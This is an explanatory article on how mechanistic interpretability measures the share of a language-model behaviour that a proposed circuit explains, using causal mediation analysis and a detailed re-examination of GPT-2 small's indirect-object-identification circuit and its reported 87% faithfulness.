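# Partial mechanistic explanations in interpretability: how much of a behaviour a proposed mechanism must account for

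## What it means to explain a share of a behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the parts inside it. Its results are usually proposed mechanisms. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and argues that a small set of the network's parts carries it out. Researchers call these parts and the connections between them a circuit. The causality literature defines a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to an effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends this definition but notes that interpretability research does not enforce it.

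A proposed mechanism rarely accounts for all of a behaviour. Suppose that a language model, given sentences that ought to end in "Mary", favours "Mary" over "John" by 4 points on average. A researcher disables every part of the model outside a proposed circuit, runs the same sentences again, and finds a margin of 3.48. The circuit has kept 87% of the score, but this figure alone is not enough to conclude that the explanation is 87% complete. The other 13% may come from parts the researcher missed that do the same job as the circuit, or from a separate mechanism that works differently. Some outside parts may add 20% while others subtract 7%. Disabling so much of the model may itself have disturbed the circuit. The circuit may also work perfectly on 87 sentences out of 100 and fail on the rest. Part of the 13% may also come from interactions between the circuit and the rest of the model, in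 which case it can't be assigned to either alone.

### Transformer components and how researchers disturb them

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has been the focus of much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs on a given input.

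Components communicate through the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as a running sum to which each layer adds its attention output and MLP output. Because layers add to the stream, information from an early layer can always reach a late one without passing through any particular head. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The 4 points in the example are the difference between two logits. This difference is the behaviour metric, the number that represents the behaviour under study.

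To learn what a component contributes, a researcher changes its activation and measures the metric again. Ablation replaces the activation with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with the value it takes on some other input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer values from other inputs, arguing that zeros and averages push a model too far from any state it could reach.

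Activation patching is a more controlled form of the same operation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Whatever the two prompts have in common stays fixed, so the experiment cannot detect the components that handle it. For instance, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will not find the components that make the answer a country. A percentage from a patching experiment is therefore a percentage of the difference between two chosen prompts, and a component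 with a share of zero may still be necessary for the behaviour.

Activations can be copied in either direction between a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of it. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Either operation normally affects everything downstream of the patched component. Path patching confines the change to a chosen connection, so that only one later component receives the altered activation. A researcher can then tell whether a head acts on the output through a second head, or acts directly while the second head amplifies or damps its signal. These two cases look identical under ordinary patching.

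### Direct effects, indirect effects and interaction

The theory behind these experiments is causal mediation analysis, which developed in statistics and epidemiology. It estimates how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, repeats a classic example about a contraceptive pill. The pill may promote thrombosis directly, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. The pill's total effect on thrombosis combines the direct effect with the indirect effect through pregnancy.

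In a linear system, suppose the cause changes the mediator by *a*, each unit of the mediator changes the outcome by *b*, and the cause also changes the outcome directly by *c*. The total effect is *ab* + *c*, and the share that passes through the mediator, which statisticians call the proportion mediated, is *ab*/(*ab* + *c*). This ratio falls outside the range of 0 to 100% when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. If the pill's direct effect were +3 and its indirect effect −2, the total would be +1 and the proportion mediated −200%. The statistics package *manymome* therefore computes the ratio only when all the effects have the same sign. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found that more than a third of them reported a proportion mediated. It warns that the ratio is unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people and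 can be large even when the underlying effects are too small to matter.

In a nonlinear system, the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only in the presence of aspirin. Treating this patient while holding aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is also zero. Yet the patient recovers when treated and taking aspirin. Pearl showed that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change (from treated to untreated), which becomes the sum of the direct and indirect effects when the system is linear. Robins and Greenland had already used much the same notion of a direct effect in a 1992 epidemiology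 paper. They pointed out that experiments on two separate groups of patients cannot measure it, because the researcher would have to observe the same people both with and without the treatment.

A neural network removes that obstacle, since anyone with access to it can run it on both inputs. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) made this point in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, where they studied gender bias in language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of their survey, credit that work with popularising causal methods in the field. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change from the first ratio to the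 second, about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the sentence and set the mediator to the value it takes with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the mediator at its original value.

They found the effect concentrated in a few places. On one set of sentences, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. The other 134 may still have had effects, since many heads reduced the effect and could offset others that raised it. They also found that direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total, which is surprising in a nonlinear model, as they noted. This result turned out to be misleading as a general guide to transformers.

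Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why, with the help of a decomposition from VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*. Write *a* for the clean input and *a′* for the corrupted one, *M*(*a*) for the mediator's activation on the clean input, and *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) for the metric when the model runs on the clean input with the mediator held at its corrupted value. Then:

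- Total effect = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a′*)
- Pure indirect effect = *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a′*)
- Pure direct effect = *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) − *Y*(*a′*)
- Interaction = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) + *Y*(*a′*)

The total effect is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the pure direct effect and the interaction. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect. Noising measures *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)), which equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. The two experiments therefore give the same result for a component only when the interaction is zero.

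Researchers use the term "natural indirect effect" for both quantities. Pearl's version holds the cause at its baseline value, so it corresponds to denoising, and Vig and colleagues follow him. VanderWeele, after Robins and Greenland, calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and keeps "natural indirect effect" for the version that includes the interaction, which corresponds to noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues adopt his usage because noising is the more common experiment. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2014) calls the two the "pure" and the "total" natural indirect effect. When an interpretability paper uses the unqualified term, readers have to check which runs the researchers compared.

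### Two heads and a total effect of 4

Cases small enough to work by hand show most clearly how far the two measurements can differ. Suppose two heads produce a model's whole behaviour, and the metric is 4 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. In one version, the heads are redundant, so the metric is 4 if either receives clean input. In the other, the metric is 4 only if both do. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these as an OR gate and an AND gate. If either head is treated as the mediator, the other is the route around it.

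| | Redundant heads | Both heads required |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, *Y*(*a*) | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted run, *Y*(*a′*) | 0 | 0 |
| Head noised, *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) | 4 | 0 |
| Head denoised, *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) | 4 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect | 4 | 0 |
| Pure direct effect | 4 | 0 |
| Interaction | −4 | 4 |
| Share by noising | 0% | 100% |
| Share by denoising | 100% | 0% |

When two heads are redundant, noising either one has no effect because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the entire effect. When the model requires both heads, the results are reversed. In both cases, the two heads' shares sum to 0% or 200%, depending on the experiment, even though together they produce the whole behaviour. If instead one head contributed 3 points and the other 1, both experiments would give shares of 75% and 25%, which sum to 100%. This happens because the contributions are additive,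 which they need not be in a transformer.

Shares can also overlap simply because two components are successive steps of one route. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising either one destroys the behaviour, so each gets a share of 100%.

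A component can transmit an effect without being necessary for it. In epidemiology, *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (2004) points out that a pure indirect effect of 50% does not mean that blocking the mediator would prevent half of the outcomes. The redundant heads are the extreme case, since each transmits 100% of the effect but blocking either one prevents none of it. Anyone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting components needs the noising figure, measured separately for each set of components to be deleted together.

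That last requirement grows quickly with the number of components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set of components equals the sum of their individual noising effects plus a separate interaction term for every subset of two or more. Ten components have 1,013 such terms. In the redundant pair, both individual effects are zero, so the pair's interaction term accounts for all 4 points.

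The size of the interaction depends on the model and the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues bound it by the product of three things: how far the change of input moves the mediator, how far it moves the route around the mediator, and how sharply the downstream computation curves between the runs. On this account, Vig and colleagues saw little interaction among attention heads because their corruption swapped only a single pronoun, "she" for "he", which moved everything only slightly. When prompts differ more, noising and denoising can rank heads in nearly unrelated orders, as they do on the name-completion task in GPT-2 medium. The interaction was practically zero for every mediator and input pair tested in 99 of 129 transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from short pieces of code. Researchers use these models to test methods for finding circuits, and the tests will tend to make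 methods that ignore interaction look better than they are.

Noising assigns all of an interaction to the mediator and denoising assigns none of it, and neither choice is better justified than the other. It seems better to report the interaction as a separate quantity. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue for this in medicine, where statisticians often treat the term as a nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of neural networks, because a large interaction indicates that a component's importance depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

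### The recovered share of a circuit

For a whole circuit, researchers usually report a recovered share, which most papers call faithfulness. Write *m*(*M*) for the metric of the full model, *m*(*C*) for the metric when only the circuit *C* remains intact, and *m*(∅) for the metric with everything ablated. Arora and colleagues give the formula in this form, with averages over a dataset in the numerator and the denominator:

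Recovered share = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

The fully ablated baseline is easy to overlook, but it changes the recovered share even when the circuit and its score stay the same. In the opening example, the model scored 4 and the circuit 3.48. If the fully ablated model scores 0, the recovered share is 87%. If ablating with averages over the dataset leaves a margin of 1, the share falls to 83%. If ablation pushes the margin to −1, in favour of the wrong name, the share rises to 90%.

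Arora and colleagues pair this ratio with a test of completeness, the requirement that the circuit include everything the model uses for the behaviour. They ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and compute the same ratio for what survives. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the recovered share and 0 on this second ratio. The two ratios do not have to sum to 1, and the gap between their sum and 1 has the same form as the interaction above, with the circuit in the place of the mediator. Suppose a circuit recovers 87%. If the rest of the model on its own recovers 40%, the gap is −27%, which suggests that much of the circuit has a duplicate elsewhere. If the rest recovers nothing alone, the gap is +13%, and the missing part appears only when the circuit and its surroundings run together. A report that gives only the 87% leaves both possibilities open. (Strictly, when the ablation uses averages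 the gap is not a mediation effect at all, since, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues note, no input produces the average activation.)

### Variance explained

Some percentages describe activations and involve no output. A researcher approximates each activation vector *x* by a reconstruction *x̂*, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features plus an error. The usual measure of fit is R-squared:

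R² = 1 − (sum of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (sum of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

Here *x̄* is the mean activation and the sums run over a dataset. One minus R² is the fraction of variance unexplained.

The share of an activation's variance that a reconstruction explains (its R²) may have little to do with how well it preserves the model's behaviour. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 9 and 1, and the model's output depends only on the coordinate with variance 1. A reconstruction that keeps that coordinate and replaces the other with its mean has an R² of 10% but preserves the output perfectly. Keeping the other coordinate instead gives an R² of 90%, but the output is then the same for every input. This happens because variance measures only how much a coordinate varies, while the coordinate's effect on the output also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it.

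### Four quantities behind one percentage

A statement that a mechanism explains some percentage of a behaviour can refer to different measurements. If it refers to a behaviour metric, the percentage depends on the metric's scale. Vig and colleagues measured bias as a ratio of probabilities, which went from 0.14 to 13.1. A mediator that moved the ratio from 0.14 to 1.35 would cover about 9% of that distance. On the scale of logit differences, which are logarithms of such ratios, the same movement would cover half. The choice of metric also affects how much mediators appear to interact. Two mediators of this size whose effects added up on the logit scale would show a large interaction on the ratio scale.

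The percentage may instead refer to the training loss, the average error in predicting the next token over ordinary text. Researchers replace some activations with a reconstruction and report how much of the increase in loss from full ablation this avoids. If the original model has a loss of 3.0, ablation raises it to 10, and the reconstruction gives 3.35, the recovered share is 95%. The model can still be clearly worse than the original, because the ablated baseline is so bad. In this example, the 0.35 rise in loss means that the model gives the correct next token about 30% less probability than before, in the geometric mean. The loss also averages over all kinds of text, so a mechanism can be essential to a rare behaviour and barely affect the loss.

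Activation variance can diverge from both of these, as the two-coordinate example shows. The remaining option is a share of prompts, the fraction on which the mechanism alone gives the right answer. This fraction doesn't depend on the size of the margin. A circuit that cuts the logit difference from 4 to 0.4 on every prompt still gives the right name a higher logit, so it succeeds on 100% of prompts with a recovered share of 10% (against a baseline of zero). Two circuits with the same recovered share of 87% can also differ in the fraction of prompts they get right. One keeps a margin of 3.48 on every prompt and is always right, while the other keeps the full 4 points on 87 prompts in 100 and gives the two names equal logits on the remaining 13.

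## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2, reported at 87 per cent

The opening example, a circuit that keeps 87% of a model's preference for "Mary" over "John", is based on a real result. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied which name GPT-2 small supplies after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and similar prompts. They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, and many later circuit studies adopted their methods and their way of reporting the result.

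### The task and the proposed algorithm

In such a sentence "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" the subject, so the researchers named the task indirect object identification. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They used this difference as their behaviour metric, which covers only the choice between the two names. The right name had an average probability of 49%, so about half of the model's probability went to other tokens.

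The proposed algorithm has three steps: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To carry it out, the heads have to move information between words. At each position, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors of that position and earlier ones, and uses the results to give each a weight. It then copies information, in the form of value vectors, mainly from the positions with high weights. Researchers say the head attends to those positions.

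| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the last word, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
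| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the last word, attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over much of the name movers' work if a researcher ablates them |

The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues count each head only at the word position where it performs its function, so the circuit includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

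### Tracing the circuit back from the output

The researchers started at the logits and worked backwards with path patching. They ran the model on an original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names in place of the original two, and saved the activations from both. In a third run, on the original sentence, they gave one head its activation from the copy, froze all the other heads at their original values, and let the MLPs recompute. This gave the input that a chosen later component would receive if only that head had changed. In a fourth run, they inserted this input into the later component, let everything after it recompute, and measured the logit difference. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

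When the researchers patched the paths from individual heads to the logits, three heads, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers fed name tokens through each head's weights and looked at which logits rose. The input name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads, the negative name movers, raised the logit difference, so they normally push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge, since confident mistakes incur a high loss in training.

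The researchers then traced which heads affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads carry two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. The researchers patched in outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed the wrong way. Reversing both took the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Across the different combinations, the logit difference was roughly the sum of 2.31 for the position signal and 0.99 for the name signal, each positive or negative according to its direction. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference. Because the two contributions are nearly additive, it makes sense here to attribute about 70% of their combined effect to the position signal.

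Going back another step, the researchers traced the values of the S-inhibition heads to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the keys of the induction heads to the previous-token heads. Three of the seven duplicate-token and induction heads have diffuse attention patterns, and the researchers called them "fuzzy".

### Why the baseline used three names

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it. Replacing activations with zero gave noisy results, so they used averages instead. The choice of sentences to average over mattered a great deal. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences no longer identifies the name but still carries the information that some name occurs twice. In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, the researchers explain that they had mistakenly averaged over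 those sentences in an earlier version. Ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads had therefore seemed to have little effect.

They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", which have no single right completion. They took a separate average for each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

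These averages still preserve whatever the two kinds of sentence share, including that a name should come next. The ablation also left all 12 MLPs in place, and the model can't do the task without them. Ablating the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, and ablating the other eleven together brings it to −1.1. The 87% is therefore the share of the preference between two names that remains when 26 heads and all the MLPs run normally and every other head is replaced by its average activation.

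### The discovery of the backup heads

Most groups in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work, so the researchers wondered whether they had missed any. They expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Path patching on the damaged model showed why. Heads that had previously contributed little were now the main contributors to the right answer. The negative name movers were subtracting less, and one had begun to help. Wang and colleagues classed eight of the newly important heads as backup name movers, choosing those that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John". They suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables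 parts of a network, had made the model robust to damage, but they left the cause open.

The result showed that their search method, patching heads one at a time, misses redundant heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that path patching can explain the whole effect and still miss redundant contributors. A circuit that includes the name movers but not their backups could score very well and still omit heads that the model can use.

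### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues responded with three criteria. Here, *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit *C* remain intact, *M* is the full model, and *C*∖*K* is the circuit after a set of heads *K* has also been ablated.

- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| should be small for every subset *K* of the circuit.
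- Minimality: for every head *v* in the circuit, there should be a subset *K* of the other heads for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46. Since the model scored 3.56, the circuit scored 3.10, or 87% of the model's score. This ratio omits the correction for a fully ablated baseline that the formula for the recovered share includes. An appendix table in the paper, which lists the circuit's score before and after the removal of a single name mover, gives a lower score of 2.62 before the removal, or 74% of the model's. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they come from different runs.

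To show why faithfulness is not enough, the researchers imagine a model with two identical and separate circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, either of which is sufficient for the behaviour. If the model scores 4, a researcher who has found only *C*₁ measures *F*(*C*₁) = 4 and a faithfulness gap of zero, a perfect result even though *C*₁ is only half of the mechanism. The completeness test exposes the omission when *K* is the whole of *C*₁. Removing *K* leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, which scores 0, while the model still has *C*₂ and scores 4. The incompleteness score is therefore 4, the largest possible. The same example shows why minimality allows other heads to be removed first. In the circuit that contains both *C*₁ and *C*₂, removing a head from *C*₁ changes nothing while *C*₂ is intact, but destroys the behaviour once *C*₂ has been removed.

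A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues chose subsets *K* in three ways: at random, one whole group at a time, and by a greedy search that added heads one by one to maximise the incompleteness score. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads.

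| | 26-head circuit | 13-head naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Incompleteness, random sets | Small | Large |
| Incompleteness, whole groups | Small | Large |
| Incompleteness, greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

The naive circuit is more faithful than the full circuit, with half as many heads. Its score is within 0.1, or 3%, of the model's, probably partly because the effects of the heads it omits cancel out. The appendix table shows that removing the two negative name movers from the full circuit raises its score to 4.07, above the intact model's. Choosing between the two circuits by recovered share alone would favour the naive one, even though the researchers knew it was missing parts.

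The random and group tests separate the naive circuit from the 26-head circuit. When the researchers removed the same sets of heads from the naive circuit and the model, the model performed much better because it still had its backup heads. The greedy search, however, found sets for which both circuits failed. Its worst score for the 26-head circuit was 3.09, which by coincidence is also 87% of the model's logit difference. With that set, *K*, removed from both, the circuit and the model were almost as far apart as the intact model is from having no preference between the names. The sets found by the search mixed heads from several groups; one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not interpret these sets, so they knew that the circuit was incomplete but not what it lacked.

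The minimality test was easier to pass. Each of the 26 heads had a suitable *K*, but for two backup heads the score changed by only 0.04 points, about 1% of the model's score. The largest change was 1.30 points, for a duplicate-token head. The formula also treats a rise in score the same as a fall. Removing the third name mover after the other two raised the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counts as evidence that the head is necessary.

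### What the researchers said was missing

Wang and colleagues list several things they did not understand, including the MLPs, the layer norms (steps that rescale the residual stream) and the origin of the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns. They had not worked out exactly what the position signal encodes, and they skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

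In the companion post, they say the logit difference varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 40%, and that they had no good explanation for this. They thought the model probably used slightly different circuits for different templates, and that they had found the one most active on average. The faithfulness score cannot show whether this is right, because it compares two averages. A circuit that scores too high on some sentences and too low on others can still match the model's mean. A reviewer of the paper raised this problem, according to a later assessment in the comments on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*. Another comment there reports that a stricter test of the hypothesis recovered only 50% of the logit difference in one version and 22% in another.

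Wang and colleagues also tested whether their account could predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. This supports the algorithm in a way that no recovered share can, although the researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account did not cover.

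### How the paper words its claim

The full title refers to "a circuit" for the task, which leaves room for others. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues present "an explanation for how GPT-2 small performs a natural language task". They give the number of heads but not the 87%, and say their criteria support the explanation but also point to "remaining gaps in our understanding". They are more specific in the introduction, where they write that the circuit "completes the bulk of this task" but fails the hardest tests. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, gives a count of 28 heads and describes the task as one "that requires logical reasoning". The version with 26 heads drops that description. The conference's programme chairs had asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and for changes to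 overstated claims.

These qualifications seem fair to the evidence, but the 87% is easier to quote than the failed greedy search. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". By 2024 the approach had become routine. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives beginners a workflow that cites Wang and colleagues for mean ablation and path patching. Its last step evaluates faithfulness but not completeness or minimality.

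Researchers now also study larger models and automate the search for circuits, but they still use the name-completion task and the three criteria. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) returns to the task and finds that, in a conventionally trained model, going beyond 85 to 90% takes a much larger circuit. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, apply all three criteria to models with three to four billion parameters. Their circuit did no better than a random set of heads when they used averages over ordinary text as the baseline, and they could distinguish the two only by using averages over closely matched prompts. They did not run the original minimality test, which removes other heads first.

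## The same circuit measured again: backups, interactions and the choice of ablation

Wang and colleagues obtained their 87% under one set of conditions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit the same and varied the conditions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

### How the score depends on the ablation

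The most important choice was whether to ablate heads or connections. Wang and colleagues defined their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads, so a head in the circuit could still affect the output through connections outside it. When Miller and colleagues ablated every connection outside the circuit, the score rose substantially. When the test used the word positions specified in the circuit, the median prompt scored well over 100%. Miller and colleagues found this concerning because this version of the test matches the original hypothesis most closely. The additional connections it removes must, on balance, have been pushing the output away from the right name.

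| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Heads | Connections | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Average over three-name sentences | Activation from one three-name sentence | Lower |
| Word positions | Circuit heads intact only where the circuit uses them | No distinction between positions | Lower |
| Sentences behind each average | About seven per template | More | Higher |
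| Order of averaging | Average the margins, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The last row changes only the arithmetic. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the original method, which divides one average by the other, gives 100%. Dividing first, prompt by prompt, gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

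The replacement value partly determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny Tracr model that computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses the position of each character. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing this information with a copy from another input changes nothing, and the connection that carries it appears unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros breaks the model. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods on such models and found that all of them missed parts of the correct circuit. But the methods used activations from other inputs, while the "correct" circuit was the one needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the methods' ablation and adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered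 the circuit perfectly.

In the name-completion task, zero ablation would also test the mechanism that makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, whereas replacing activations with their averages over three-name sentences leaves that mechanism in place. Both methods are acceptable, but they measure different tasks.

Two other published circuits were just as sensitive. One, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all the model's activations with averages reduces its accuracy to about a third, which is chance. Replacing them with activations from another prompt reduces it to 0%, because that prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model gives that sport instead. The circuit was proposed only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so Miller and colleagues do not treat the circuit's low score as a refutation.

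The 87% is therefore a legitimate measurement, but it can't be compared with another circuit's score unless both were measured under the same conditions, which is rare. Miller and colleagues surveyed seven studies, and no two used the same combination of methodological choices.

### Removing every head does less damage than removing 26

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the same circuit again by noising. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences, each with an original and a three-name sentence from the same template. They replaced heads' activations on the original with those from its partner, at every position, and recorded how far the logit difference fell:

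- Replacing the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75.
- Replacing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44.
- Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68.

Removing every head thus did less damage than removing 26 of them. This was true of 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it isn't an artefact of averaging. The two separate losses add up to 6.19, which is about 2.5 more than the loss from removing everything. The difference is the cross-interaction between the two groups, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured at −2.52:

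4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67

This agrees with 3.68 up to rounding. The cross-interaction is negative here because the sum counts losses, and the same quantity is positive in the opening section's formula, which counts gains.

While the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads help, since removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the output towards the wrong name, so removing them too (all 144 heads in total) raises the logit difference by 1.08 (2.52 minus 1.44).

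The same figures give a recovered share. With every head replaced, the model is 3.68 points below its normal score, and with only the circuit intact it is 1.44 below. The circuit therefore recovers 2.24 of 3.68 points, or 61%. Part of the gap from 87% is to be expected, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues used single sentences instead of averages and did not distinguish between word positions, and Miller and colleagues found that both choices lower the score. (The 87% also omits the correction for a fully ablated baseline.)

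On their own, the other 118 heads leave the model 4.75 points below normal, which is worse than having no heads at all, so their share of the effect is −29%. The remaining 39% therefore can't be read as the work of a second mechanism among them. The circuit's share and theirs sum to 32%, and the other 68% of the effect appears only when the circuit and the other heads run together.

### Heads that noising misses and heads that denoising misses

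The same problem affects individual heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9), one of the three name movers, at 2.575 by denoising and 0.294 by noising. These scores are 70% and 8% of the 3.68 points lost when all heads are replaced.

| Head | Role | Denoising (rank of 144) | Noising (rank of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
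| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) |

Denoising starts from a run on three unrelated names, in which no head promotes "Mary", so restoring L9H9 alone makes a large difference. Noising starts from the normal run, in which other heads also promote "Mary" and later heads adjust when one of them is disrupted, so disrupting L9H9 has little effect. Noising alone would make L9H6 look like one of the most harmful heads in the model, although it also promotes "Mary".

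The early heads show the opposite pattern. L5H5 helps detect that "John" occurs twice, information that is useful only if later heads use it to choose between "Mary" and "John". A run on three unrelated names involves no such choice, so restoring L5H5 there has almost no effect. In the normal run, the rest of the mechanism depends on L5H5, and removing it lowers the score by more than a point.

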